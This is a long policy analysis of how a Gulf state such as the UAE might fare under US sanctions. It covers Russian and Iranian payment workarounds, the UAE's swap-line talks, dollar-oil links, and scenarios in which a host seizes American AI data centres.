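China Track uses neither SWIFT nor accounts at Western banks. In April 2025 it cleared payments once a week, and the money usually arrived within two days, bankers told Reuters (The Standard's *China Track bank netting system shields Russia China trade from Western eyes*). It covered suppliers in 11 Chinese provinces and goods not under sanctions, and the bank had to authorise every payment. It cost about 1 per cent for imports, compared with 2–4 per cent outside the system and up to 12 per cent at the worst point in 2024. The bankers had an interest in praising their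 service, but the fall in costs fits the trade figures.

A Gulf state could afford fees like these, even at 12 per cent. The UAE's imports from China came to about $66 billion in 2024. Fees on the payments for all of them would be about $8 billion a year at 12 per cent, or $660 million at 1 per cent.

Netting, which sets exports against imports, would work less well for the UAE than for Russia because the UAE sells China less than it buys. China bought about $36 billion of goods from the UAE in 2024, so netting could cover only 55 per cent of what the UAE owed Chinese suppliers. Saudi Arabia sold China more than it bought, so netting could in principle cover everything it owed.

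Sellers also charged Russia more. Prices of Chinese goods under export controls rose by an average of 87 per cent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for similar goods shipped elsewhere, according to a BOFIT study described in The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). If Russians paid the same as other buyers in 2021, they were paying about 70 per cent more by 2024. A Gulf host would face a similar mark-up on spare parts for its data centres, because Chinese suppliers would know it had few other sources.

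China also traded with Russia but invested little there. The economist Ribakova (2025) told a US congressional commission that Chinese companies had announced investments worth $200 billion in Russia, but that most of the projects remained largely theoretical.

Russia has withstood sanctions for more than four years in the limited sense that its imports, banks and currency still function, but its economy has suffered. CCXI reports that inflation fell from 9.5 per cent in 2024 to 6 per cent in 2025, while growth slowed to 1 per cent and the central bank's main interest rate was still 16 per cent at the end of the year.

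### What BRICS and the SCO said and did about attacks on Iran

Israel and then the United States bombed Iran in June 2025. The SCO condemned the Israeli strikes within a day, but India said it had taken no part in discussing the statement. BRICS expressed "grave concern" later that month and condemned the strikes when it met in Rio in July. In September the SCO's leaders, including India's prime minister, condemned both Israel and the United States by name.

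No member of either organisation fought for Iran or imposed sanctions on the attackers. Russia had signed a strategic partnership treaty with Iran that January, but it does not oblige either country to defend the other.

Iran's partners tried to protect it from sanctions at the United Nations. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany started a procedure to restore the UN sanctions that the Security Council had lifted under the 2015 nuclear deal. China and Russia proposed a six-month delay. Pakistan, an SCO member, and Algeria, a member of the New Development Bank, voted with them, but nine countries voted against and the sanctions returned on 28 September. China and Russia could not use their vetoes to stop this, because the council had designed the procedure in 2015 so that sanctions would return unless it voted to keep them lifted.

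China and Russia then declared the restored sanctions void, which at least gave their companies a legal argument for ignoring them. No such procedure for restoring sanctions exists for the UAE or Saudi Arabia, so either country could still hope that China or Russia would veto UN sanctions against it.

In the war that began in February 2026, Iran got even less support from BRICS, which did not condemn the attacks on Iran now that Iran was firing at the UAE. The SCO's leaders did condemn the attacks in Bishkek, but again no member joined the fighting on Iran's side.

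### Iranian oil and Chinese yuan

China has done more for Iran by buying its oil. Before the war it bought roughly nine-tenths of Iran's crude exports, well over a million barrels a day. *China's Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* (Ayres and Tsering, 2025), a staff paper for a US congressional commission, describes how the trade works. Ageing tankers that conceal their movements carry the oil to China, where independent refineries buy it at a discount and customs data show a false origin. Regional banks handle the payments through intermediaries and shell companies, often in Hong Kong.

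Iran receives much of the payment in yuan, which is hard to spend outside China. One solution is close to barter. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2025 that a Chinese buyer of Iranian oil was paying into a fund that paid Chinese contractors for building work in Iran. Up to $8.4 billion passed through this arrangement in 2024. Iran received roads and power plants but had little choice of supplier. A Gulf host could sell oil in the same way, but it already has plenty of roads and would have a greater need for food and aircraft parts.

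Paying in yuan can't protect oil shipments. While the US Navy blockades Iranian ports, a refinery in Shandong can buy Iranian crude only if a tanker gets through.

The timing suggests that membership of BRICS and the SCO was not why China bought Iran's oil. China's purchases recovered strongly from 2020, but Iran did not join the SCO until 2023 or BRICS until 2024. India, a member of both, stopped buying Iranian oil in 2019 under American pressure and did not start again when Iran joined. Membership does not seem to explain Russia's trade with China either. Russia had belonged to both organisations for more than a decade before the 2022 invasion, but its trade with China jumped by about two-thirds between 2021 and 2024, as Western suppliers left and Russian oil became cheap.

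Membership may have helped indirectly. Xi and Putin meet often at BRICS and SCO summits, and officials who know one another can arrange discreet banking links more easily. But the opening of accounts at border banks in 2024 followed a bilateral visit. Ayres and Tsering find that large Chinese banks generally comply when the threat of secondary sanctions is credible, while smaller, more insulated banks serve Russia and Iran. That division reflects the banks' exposure to the dollar and would probably be the same without BRICS and the SCO.

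### Iranian money in the UAE

Iran has long used Dubai to trade and bank with the rest of the world, so the UAE could hurt it badly despite being a fellow BRICS member. In the spring of 2026 the UAE threatened to freeze billions of dollars of Iranian assets. This could have cut one of Iran's most important economic lifelines, according to *The Wall Street Journal*'s report in To Vima. The UAE would also have lost profitable trade and might have frightened other depositors who face political risks, such as Russians.

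In June, however, the UAE agreed to release billions of dollars for Iran, according to four sources who spoke to Reuters. Two put the total at $10 billion and two at $20 billion, and about $3 billion had already arrived. The sources who gave the higher figure said Iran had promised to stop attacking the UAE in return. Reuters could not establish whether the money belonged to the UAE or came from blocked Iranian accounts there or elsewhere (Mills, Rashad and Ghaddar, 2026, *Exclusive-UAE to unlock billions of dollars for Iran, sources say*). An Emirati official did not confirm the transfer and said the UAE was promoting de-escalation.

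The day before the Reuters report, US Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote that funds from Iranian accounts would pay for any damage Iran did to America's Gulf allies (Al-Monitor's *Bessent says Iran's frozen assets will pay for Gulf damage, Hormuz tolls* (2026)). The UAE may still have had Washington's approval, since the two governments were then negotiating an end to the war with Iran that could have included the release of frozen oil revenue.

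The UAE threatened a freeze while under attack, reportedly paid for a truce, and suspended financial dealings with Iran in August when it believed the truce had failed. The suspension presumably stopped any payments still due. BRICS membership did not determine what happened to the money at any stage.

If the UAE moved its savings to China or India to escape an American freeze, it would depend on those governments much as Iran depended on Abu Dhabi. They might treat it well, but they would have the same power over its money and could use that power in a dispute unrelated to American compute.

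### Is a Gulf state more like Russia or Iran?

The UAE is richer per person than Russia or Iran and has good relations with far more American allies. In most other respects that matter under sanctions, it is in a weaker position.

| | Russia | Iran | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Major grain exporter | Grows much of its food but imports animal feed and cooking oil | Imports most of its food, often put at 80–90% |
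| Foreign banking | Large domestic market and its own card and message systems | Little access to foreign banks for most of the past 15 years | International financial centre |
| Currency | Floating since 2014 | Several exchange rates | Fixed to the dollar since 1997 |
| Time to prepare | Eight years, from 2014 to 2022 | Decades | Little, unless it prepares before a takeover |
| Usefulness to China | Oil, gas, a long land border and military cooperation | Cheap oil | Oil, a trading hub and possibly advanced chips |

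Dependence on imported food hurts the UAE less than the percentage suggests, because the country has only about 11 million people, food is a small part of its import bill, and American sanctions usually exempt food and medicine. But an exemption helps only if a bank will handle the payment. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, many European banks refused even permitted payments. Britain, France and Germany opposed the American sanctions and set up a company called INSTEX to keep some trade going. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, before they closed it in 2023. To keep buying European food, the UAE would therefore need willing banks as well as sympathetic governments.

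Dependence on foreign banks is probably the difference from Russia and Iran that would hurt a Gulf host most. When foreign banks cut Russia off, most Russians could still buy groceries with Russian cards. Dubai earns much of its income from foreign companies, travellers and investors, who use it because its banks connect them to the rest of the world. Nearly nine in ten UAE residents are foreigners, and many send part of their wages home each month. If those transfers stopped, some would leave, including engineers at the data centres. Iranians and Russians found it much harder to move abroad.

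Russia's floating rouble lost about a third of its value in the two weeks after the invasion. The central bank raised its main interest rate to 20 per cent, and the government made exporters sell 80 per cent of their foreign earnings for roubles. By May 2022 the rouble was stronger than before the invasion. The UAE could give up the dirham's dollar peg and impose similar controls, and it could collect oil revenue more easily because the state owns the main exporter. But foreign residents accept wages in dirhams because they know how many dollars or rupees they will get for them. If the rate became uncertain, they would have more reason than Russians had to rush to move their money out.

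Iran's currency shows how far such a fall can go. A dollar cost about 60,000 rials on the open market in spring 2018 and about 1.4 million at the end of 2025, even though China bought Iranian oil throughout. Iranians still use rials, so Iran arguably met the modest standard for a working currency, though few Emirati savers would agree.

Russia began preparing after the first Western sanctions in 2014. It launched its own card network and an alternative to SWIFT, and moved much of its reserves into gold and yuan. It still needed about six months after the December 2023 order to get accounts at small Chinese banks. Under the earlier assumptions for a severe freeze, the UAE would run out of usable dollars in about 11 weeks. It could get such accounts faster than Russia did by copying methods that Russian and Iranian traders, some of them living in Dubai, already know. It could also open the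 accounts in advance, at the risk of alerting Washington.

Russia has more to offer China than a Gulf state does. According to Ayres and Tsering, China wants cheap energy, support for its payment systems and a neighbour that draws American attention away from Asia. A sanctioned UAE could provide the first two, but it is a smaller trading partner than Russia, and China could replace Emirati oil more easily than Russian pipeline gas. Saudi Arabia matters more than the UAE because it sells China more oil. If China's largest banks refused payments from Russia, they would be unlikely to take a greater risk for the UAE unless it offered them something Russia could not, such as chips.

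The UAE's best advantage is that fewer countries might join the sanctions than joined those on Russia. If the US acted alone, the UAE could still use its euros and yen, and European exporters could sell to it without breaking their own countries' laws. But the exporters' banks would still have to choose between serving Emirati customers and keeping their access to dollar clearing in New York.

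## The threat to sell oil in yuan as bargaining power

A Gulf host wouldn't need to trade as Russia and Iran do if Washington decided that sanctions would harm the United States too much. In April 2026 the UAE told American officials that a shortage of dollars might force it to sell oil for Chinese yuan. President Trump and his Treasury secretary responded warmly, but there is no public sign that the UAE got the swap line it had raised with American officials. The Treasury also kept penalising banks in the UAE that it accused of handling Iranian money.

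### What the UAE raised in Washington

The UAE's central bank governor, Khaled Mohamed Balama, discussed a dollar swap line with Treasury Secretary Bessent and other Treasury and Federal Reserve officials in mid-April. The Emiratis called the idea preliminary and precautionary and made no formal request, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report in To Vima. They said the UAE had avoided the worst economic effects of the war with Iran but might still need a lifeline. They also argued that Trump's decision to attack Iran had dragged their country into the conflict.

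In the same talks, the UAE warned that if it ran out of dollars, it would turn to yuan for oil sales and "other transactions". It did not threaten to do this to punish Washington for refusing a swap line. The only accounts of the warning come from unnamed American officials.

On 21 April Trump confirmed on television that he was considering a swap. The next day Bessent told senators that "many of our Gulf allies have requested swap lines" and that such lines helped to prevent disorderly sales of American assets (Treasury & Risk, 2026). Two days later Bessent wrote that new lines would strengthen the dollar, partly by "countering the growth of problematic, alternative payment systems" (Bloomberg Government, *Bessent Casts Potential New Swap Lines as Boost to Dollar’s Role*, 2026). He named none, but mBridge fits the description. This is the best evidence that the UAE's ties to China gave it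 some bargaining power.

Emirati officials denied needing the money. The ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said that any such suggestion "misreads the facts" and cited reserves of more than $300 billion (The National's *UAE economy highly resilient, ambassador to US says*, 2026). By then the central bank's own figure for reserves had fallen to $277 billion. In May the trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, confirmed the talks but called a swap line an "elite matter" that was "not about bailing out" (Fitzgerald, *What are currency swap lines and how do they work?*, 2026). He gave no size or timetable (The Standard's *UAE says it is discussing currency swap line with US*).

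### Why the Treasury was the likelier lender

The Federal Reserve has standing swap lines with only five central banks: those of Britain, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and the euro area. It opened temporary lines to nine others in 2020. Its policy committee normally approves a line when a dollar shortage abroad could damage American banks and markets, and the UAE has fewer ties to those markets than earlier recipients. Some of the officials who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal* therefore thought the committee would refuse the UAE a line.

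Geopolitics played no explicit part when the Fed chose its swap-line partners in 2007 and 2008, according to the meeting transcripts cited in Axios' *How a swap line for Persian Gulf allies would break with the past* (2026). Being an ally has also not been enough to get a permanent line. South Korea, which hosts American troops, pushed for a network of permanent lines after the financial crisis, but Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, opposed the idea.

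Kevin Warsh, whom Trump nominated to chair the Fed in 2026, seemed more open to working with the government. He told senators that Fed officials did not deserve "the same special deference" in international finance as in monetary policy. At the Fed's meeting in late April, a few officials suggested extending the terms of swap lines beyond one year, according to Kitco's *US Fed officials propose prolonging dollar swap lines to underpin stability* (2026). That would help central banks that already had swap lines, but the UAE did not have one.

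The Treasury could act without the Fed or a vote in Congress by using its Exchange Stabilization Fund, a pool of money for intervening in currency markets. Bessent had used the fund in October 2025 to offer Argentina a $20 billion swap line before its midterm elections, and the Treasury announced in January that Argentina had repaid everything it drew, according to The Global Treasurer's *Scott Bessent’s ‘Swap Diplomacy’* (2026).

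The fund is small by Emirati standards. It holds $23.5 billion in Treasury securities and $19.3 billion in foreign currencies and securities, according to *What swap, Gulf?* (Lichfield and Rajaobelina-Phipps, 2026). Axios puts its size at $218 billion, probably because Axios counts special drawing rights, an IMF reserve asset that is harder to lend. If Argentina drew its full $20 billion again and Mexico drew its $9 billion line, about $14 billion would remain, enough to cover less than three weeks of outflows from the UAE at $5 billion a week.

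Brad Setser, an economist at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the UAE was better suited to the New York Fed's existing programme for turning Treasury bonds into dollars than to a swap line. He told Semafor (*Questions swirl over UAE currency swap*, 2026) that the Emiratis may have asked for a swap line simply to alert Bessent to what the war was costing them.

Neither government appears to have announced a swap line by early December 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Central Bank Currency Swaps Tracker*, updated in late October, cites Argentina's line as an example of Treasury lending and does not mention one for the UAE. The talks may have continued in private, or the UAE may have lost interest after the worst of the Iranian attacks.

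### Leverage or dependence

Responsible Statecraft's *UAE's dollar swap threats show how brittle these US alliances can be* argues that the UAE didn't need the money and was using its leverage to seek compensation for a war it had not chosen and a say in any deal with Iran. Crown Prince Khaled had just signed dozens of economic agreements in Beijing, which made the warning more convincing. But the article calls the move "posturing", because Emirati wealth funds still invest mainly in the United States and Europe.

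The article cites Saudi Arabia as a precedent for the warning. According to the article, Saudi Arabia began accepting yuan for oil in 2023, and the Biden administration then offered it closer security ties. There is little public evidence that Saudi Arabia has regularly sold oil in yuan. The security talks were also part of an American effort to get Saudi Arabia to recognise Israel, so they would probably have happened anyway.

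The other reading is that the UAE turned to Washington in a crisis because it needed dollars to defend its peg and only Washington could supply them. China could have offered more yuan, but that would not have met the need. The UAE's finances that month were mixed. It gave Bahrain a swap line of about $5 billion, but Abu Dhabi paid a premium to borrow about $4 billion quickly from private investors.

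Ziad Daoud, an economist at Bloomberg, thought the UAE mainly wanted to join the few central banks with standing lines. "Status matters more than dollars," he said. If so, the UAE was using the possibility of closer ties to China to seek closer ties to the United States. Lichfield and Rajaobelina-Phipps suggest that Washington may also have wanted to reward the UAE for leaving OPEC, the oil exporters' group, a decision it announced on 28 April.

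Both readings are partly right. The UAE had leverage because it was an ally asking for help that Washington could easily give. By contrast, a host that had taken over American compute would be asking Washington to give up its main way to get that compute back. A swap line would also have made the UAE more vulnerable in such a dispute, because Washington could have refused to let it draw the dollars.

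Even as an ally, the UAE did not persuade the Treasury to leave its banks alone:

- In April, in the same week as the swap talks, the Treasury warned banks in the UAE, Hong Kong, China and Oman about Iranian money. Arab News' *US Treasury warns UAE, Hong Kong banks over Iran-linked money flows* (2026) describes the letters as a first step towards possible secondary sanctions.
- On 28 August FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes office, proposed to bar the Emirati branches of Banque Misr, an Egyptian bank, from correspondent accounts in the United States under Section 311.
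- Around the start of December it proposed the same for the Emirati branches of Pakistan's United Bank Limited. The Treasury alleges in US Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Targets UAE Branches of Pakistan-Based Bank* that they processed hundreds of millions of dollars for Iran.

The two banks are foreign, and neither measure targeted the Emirati government. But the measures show that the US government was willing to cut banks in the UAE off from the dollar only months after hearing the warning about yuan.

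### How much the dollar depends on Gulf oil

Pricing oil in dollars is said to support the currency in three ways. Every importing country needs dollars to buy oil, so its central bank keeps some in reserve. Exporters earn more dollars than they spend and invest the surplus in American bonds and shares, which helps the US government borrow cheaply. Oil is also a cost in manufacturing and transport, so other companies find it convenient to use the same currency. Ma (2026), in *UAE officials reportedly warned they may be forced to use yuan*, traces the pricing of oil in dollars to Saudi Arabia's decision in 1974 to price its exports that way.

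Deutsche Bank analysts warned in March 2026 that the war could weaken this arrangement. They thought damage to Gulf economies might lead governments to draw down their foreign savings, and cited reports that ships might be allowed through the Strait of Hormuz in exchange for oil payments in yuan. Iran has since begun charging for passage in yuan and digital currencies, according to Lichfield and Rajaobelina-Phipps.

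Oil can be paid for in yuan and still be priced in dollars, and the seller can still keep its savings in dollars. A Chinese refinery can agree to pay $80 a barrel and send the equivalent in yuan. If the UAE then sells the yuan for dollars and buys Treasury bonds, the United States loses very little. The loss would be greater if the UAE kept the yuan or invested it in China.

The sums are also small. In 2024, before the war, the UAE exported about 2.7 million barrels of crude a day, of which roughly 700,000 went to China. At that year's average price of about $80 a barrel, its annual sales to China were worth

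700,000 × $80 × 365 ≈ $20 billion.

The table compares Gulf crude sales with two measures of the dollar's use. The first is world goods trade invoiced in dollars, taken here as $12 trillion a year, or half of all goods trade. The second is large dollar payments through CHIPS, about $1.8 trillion each working day.

| Crude sales moved from dollars to yuan | Value a year | Share of goods trade in dollars | Share of CHIPS payments |
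|---|---|---|---|
| UAE to China | $20bn | 0.2% | 0.004% |
| UAE to all buyers | $80bn | 0.7% | 0.02% |
| Saudi Arabia to China | $46bn | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Saudi Arabia to all buyers | $175bn | 1.5% | 0.04% |

Trade is a fairer comparison than CHIPS payments, most of which are for financial transactions such as currency trades. Even so, if both countries sold all their crude for yuan, only about 2 per cent of dollar trade in goods would switch to yuan. A year of Emirati crude sales to China equals about 15 minutes of CHIPS payments, averaged over a 24-hour day.

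Washington might worry more that others could follow. Companies use the dollar partly because everyone else does, so each large exporter that left would give the rest a little less reason to stay. But for the same reason, the first to leave would be at a disadvantage. Paul Blustein of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argues that the dollar's position also depends on America's large financial markets and the freedom to move money in and out of them. China's capital controls deny the yuan that advantage. Dan Alamariu, a strategist at the research firm Alpine Macro, called a yuan-based oil market "far-fetched" and thought that China's links with Iran gave the Gulf states more reason to stay close to Washington.

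The UAE has not clearly shifted its savings away from the dollar since the warning. Its holdings of US Treasury securities fell by 6.9 per cent in September but were still higher than a year earlier, according to Arab News.

### Tariff threats against BRICS

Trump has threatened tariffs even over talk of replacing the dollar. On 30 November 2024, before taking office, he demanded that BRICS countries promise not to create a common currency or back another one in the dollar's place. He wrote that they would otherwise face tariffs of 100 per cent. He repeated the threat in January 2025. On 6 July, as BRICS leaders met in Rio, he threatened an extra 10 per cent tariff on any country that aligned itself with the group's "anti-American policies".

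Trump did not impose either tariff. Brazil and India each faced rates of up to 50 per cent from August 2025, but he attributed the extra charges to the prosecution of Brazil's former president Jair Bolsonaro and India's purchases of Russian oil. The UAE, a BRICS member, paid the same general rate of 10 per cent as Saudi Arabia, which had not joined.

Trump's threats may still have worked, and they seem to have affected BRICS governments more than their talk of leaving the dollar affected him. India's government said it had no interest in replacing the dollar, BRICS did not create a currency, and fear of angering Washington helped keep Saudi Arabia from joining.

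Since February 2026 Trump has had fewer ways to carry out such a threat. The Supreme Court's ruling that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs took away his quickest tool, but other laws remain:

- Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows a tariff of up to 15 per cent for 150 days to deal with a balance-of-payments problem. Trump used it for a worldwide tariff within days of the ruling. It normally applies to all countries, so it suits a campaign against BRICS poorly.
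- Section 301 of the same act allows tariffs on a single country, but only after an investigation finds that the country's policies unfairly burden American trade. Merely belonging to BRICS would be hard to present that way.
- Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows tariffs on products whose import threatens national security, such as steel and aluminium.
- Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930 allows tariffs of up to 50 per cent on countries that discriminate against American goods. Presidents left it unused for decades, and a tariff based on BRICS membership would probably end up in court.

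Tariffs would hardly hurt the UAE in any case. The United States bought about $7.5 billion of Emirati goods in 2024, so an extra 10 per cent tariff would have cost at most $750 million that year. Washington could do more damage by delaying export licences for AI chips. The ruling on tariffs doesn't affect those licences, and American officials who distrust the UAE's links with China already have a reason to refuse them.

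### Would a Gulf state carry out the threat?

Washington would hold back from sanctions if

p × L > V

where L is the loss it would suffer if the host abandoned the dollar, p is the chance that sanctions would make the host do so, and V is what Washington expects to gain from the sanctions. The UAE could make either a small threat that Washington would believe or a large one that it would doubt.

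The small threat is to sell oil to China for yuan. The UAE could do this fairly easily, because it buys about $66 billion of Chinese goods a year and could spend the whole $20 billion on them. In March 2023 the French company TotalEnergies set a modest precedent by selling a cargo of liquefied natural gas from the UAE to China's state oil company CNOOC for yuan. Washington did not punish anyone for that sale, but it also had little reason to fear it. In the formula, p is high and L is close to zero.

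The UAE's bigger threat is to sell all its oil for yuan and invest the proceeds outside the United States. Japan buys more Emirati crude than China does, and its refiners would have little reason to pay in yuan. The UAE would also lose about $1.5 billion a week in dollar income while its central bank still had to supply dollars at the fixed exchange rate. If this raised outflows from $5 billion to $6.5 billion a week, reserves of $270 billion would last about 42 weeks instead of 54, even if none were frozen. The UAE could sell the yuan for dollars to support the peg, but it would then still depend on the dollar.

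The UAE could avoid this problem by abandoning the dollar peg first. Kuwait did so in May 2007, when it tied its dinar to a basket of currencies after the falling dollar had made imports more expensive. Its banks and trade carried on normally. But Kuwait acted in a calm period, with access to its reserves, and the dollar is thought to have kept the largest weight in the basket. If the UAE dropped its peg during a dispute with Washington, the change could start a run on the dirham.

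Under a complete freeze, the UAE could no longer use its dollars and would have to sell its oil for yuan or other currencies, as Russia and Iran do now. The threat to do so would then be entirely believable, but Washington would already have accepted the loss of dollar oil sales when it decided on the freeze.

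## What would happen if a Gulf host took over American compute

If the UAE expelled OpenAI from Stargate UAE and let Chinese companies use the chips, a severe American freeze could leave the country without available dollars in about 11 weeks. Its swap line with China would add one week. The chips would probably still be running by then, but OpenAI's engineers and models would be gone. After a milder takeover, such as an order to serve Emirati customers first, the host would probably keep its savings but lose future chips, which BRICS, the SCO and mBridge can't supply.

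### Four forms of takeover

Published analyses of Gulf compute mention a takeover but don't examine its consequences. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* (2025) suggests that Gulf states might freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers or "try to seize control of the chips" if AI became so important that they wanted more control. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host states could gain leverage over Washington in a crisis, because relocating data centres is expensive.

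The table ranks four forms of takeover by severity. The ranking and the expected American responses are inferences, based partly on how Washington has treated Turkey and other partners.

| Form | What the host would do | Likely first American response |
|---|---|---|
| Priority for local users | Order the site to serve Emirati customers first | Complaints, talks and slower chip deliveries |
| State administration | Put an official in charge of the operator | Loss of export approval, perhaps blocking of the operator |
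| Expulsion | Remove American staff and users but keep the chips | Blocking of the companies involved and warnings to banks |
| Access for China | Let Chinese companies or agencies use the site | Sanctions on large banks, perhaps a reserve freeze |

An order giving priority to local users could look like ordinary regulation. According to early reports, the 2025 agreement allotted G42 a fifth of the UAE's 500,000 chips a year and American companies the rest. If the UAE raised the local share to two-fifths, it would shift 100,000 chips a year from American to Emirati users without physically seizing any machines. Some commentators have proposed "data embassies", where American law would govern data held in the Gulf. A data embassy would make the order harder to justify, but the host would still control the building and its electricity.

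State administration of American data centres in the UAE would break a US condition, even if every American engineer stayed at work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in May 2025 that Washington would authorise advanced data centres there only if they worked with approved operators such as Oracle and OpenAI, according to The National (2025).

Expelling OpenAI would remove people who help run Stargate UAE. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* describes the company as a co-operator of the site as well as its main tenant. G42 would have the buildings, and probably already owns the chips, but it would have to manage a very large cluster without its partner.

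Giving China access would be the most serious step, even if the chips stayed in Abu Dhabi, because Chinese engineers could use them remotely. According to the same Foundation for American Innovation article, US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had allegedly given technology to the Chinese company Huawei. China's military later used it to extend the range of air-to-air missiles. Washington would be unlikely to treat a second case as a commercial dispute.

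### What the Netherlands took at Nexperia

The Netherlands recently put Nexperia under partial state control. Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. It is based in Nijmegen, but the Chinese company Wingtech owns it, and before the dispute about 70 per cent of its final assembly and testing took place in Dongguan, in southern China.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act against Nexperia. No minister had used the Act since 1952. It let him block or reverse company decisions while production continued (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). The government suspected Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly moving money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity. The United States had also put Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, under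 export controls, and the Dutch wanted an exemption for Nexperia.

A week later an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to a trustee. Members of the company's board had brought the case, and the Dutch government says it had no part in the decision (Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025)).

China retaliated on 4 October, four days after the Dutch order, by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Nexperia had only about 5 per cent of the market for this type of automotive chip, but hundreds of control units in a modern car contain its parts. On 27 October Honda halved production at a plant in Canada, according to Caixin Global's *China-Netherlands Tussle Over Nexperia Threatens Global Auto Supply Chain* (2025).

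Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it. China had already eased its restrictions as part of a trade truce with the United States (Daily Sabah, *Netherlands suspends control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia*). Beijing called the Dutch decision a "first step" (Inayatullah, 2025, *Netherlands to give up control of Nexperia in China dispute*). But Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia, because the court's measures stayed in force, as Nexperia (2025) pointed out the same day.

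A year later, Nexperia had in effect split in two. Its headquarters had stopped sending wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, to the Dongguan plant, which also lost access to head-office data and some computer systems. The plant then found Chinese wafer suppliers and built a largely independent supply chain in under eleven months, according to 任 (2026), *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp*. That account comes from a Chinese state website and relies on the plant's managers, but Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) also reports a gradual recovery.

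Nexperia's Dutch side lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries and recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025, nearly three times its operating income before those losses (Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026)). The dispute over the company is still in court. In August 2026 a court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan ($320 million) of Nexperia's assets. In November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing the company or face fines of up to €300 million (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)).

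China hurt Nexperia quickly with one export restriction and no financial sanctions, which is worrying for a Gulf host. The Dutch also had a powerful ally, the United States, whose truce with China covered their dispute. The UAE would need China to do the same for it in talks with Washington. Nexperia's Dongguan plant could turn to Chinese wafer makers, but the Gulf has no makers of advanced AI chips.

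### Export controls and technical dependence

For years Washington controlled Emirati purchases of advanced chips mainly through individual export licences. In July 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE to a more favoured export-control group. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) says the change gives the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered" access to the best American AI technology.

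Only approved entities can get AI chips without a licence, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) adds that the recipient and all end users must be on the approved list. Washington could therefore end G42's licence-free access by removing it from the list. It could do so quickly, since the July rule easing the controls took effect when the government filed it, four days before publication (Global Sanctions' *US eases UAE export controls* (2026)).

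The new rule may also give the UAE less reason to attempt a takeover on China's behalf. Just Security points out that Washington had restricted remote Chinese access through licence conditions that no longer apply. G42 might be able to rent some of its own computing power to Chinese customers, depending on whether Washington counts them as end users. Doing so would risk G42's place on the approved list but wouldn't require it to expel anyone.

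Chips already in the country would keep working after Washington cut off new ones, because Nvidia's basic software runs on the machines themselves and doesn't need authorization from a remote server for each calculation. But the host would lose updates, security fixes and replacement parts.

Hardware failures would slowly reduce the site's capacity. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 Nvidia chips in 2024, faulty chips or chip memory interrupted the training 220 times in 54 days. If each fault had permanently disabled a chip, Meta would have lost about 2 per cent of its chips in 11 weeks at that rate, and 9 per cent in a year. Many faulty chips can return to work, so the real loss might be lower. But a broken network switch or cooling pump can stop hundreds of chips at once, and the war is already delaying spare parts.

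CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* calls the Gulf's relationship with the United States "asymmetric interdependence", with the Gulf providing energy and the United States the advanced technology. It describes China as a viable alternative supplier for the UAE and Saudi Arabia. China may be able to supply AI models and small data centres, but replacing Stargate UAE's hardware would be much harder. Projections cited by Just Security in 2025 put that year's production of Huawei's main AI chips at about 400,000. All of these are less advanced than Nvidia's best, and China would probably need them at home. Huawei's first announced deployment abroad, in Malaysia, involved 3,000 chips.

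### The severest case over a year

Suppose the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE is running, and the UAE expels the American staff, keeps the chips and gives Chinese companies access. The timetable below is conjecture. It assumes, as before, that Washington can freeze 80 per cent of the UAE's $270 billion in reserves and that $5 billion leaves each week.

In the first days, American companies could act before their government. OpenAI could cancel passwords and encryption keys and try to erase its models, and Oracle and Cisco could end remote support. The Treasury could immediately block G42 and Khazna, and the Commerce Department could stop exports of new chips and parts. If Washington also blocked the UAE's central bank, the country would lose the use of $216 billion and keep $54 billion. Most shops would still be stocked and the installed chips would still run, but depositors would start to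 worry.

In the first weeks, foreign banks would begin to refuse Emirati payments for fear of secondary sanctions. If residents changed 5 per cent of their dirham deposits into dollars, they would draw $28 billion from the central bank, more than half of what it had left. The government would probably ration dollars before that happened. American engineers could not legally work for a blocked company, and many others might leave if they doubted the value of their pay. Nvidia would stop replacing failed equipment, so the host would have to use spares or buy from smugglers.

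The central bank would run out of usable dollars after about 11 weeks. It would then have to let the dirham fall or keep most people from buying foreign currency. Food and medicine would probably still arrive, since the government could put them first, but importers of other goods would struggle. Russia took about six months to open new payment channels through small Chinese banks, so similar channels might come too late to help.

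By the end of the first year, the UAE might have settled into a smaller economy that sold oil to China for yuan and bought mostly Chinese goods. Dubai would have lost much of its business as a financial centre. The chips would be a year older, and the UAE could not buy better American ones. OpenAI could move its work to other data centres. A new 100 MW site takes about two years to build in the United States, but American companies already have many under way.

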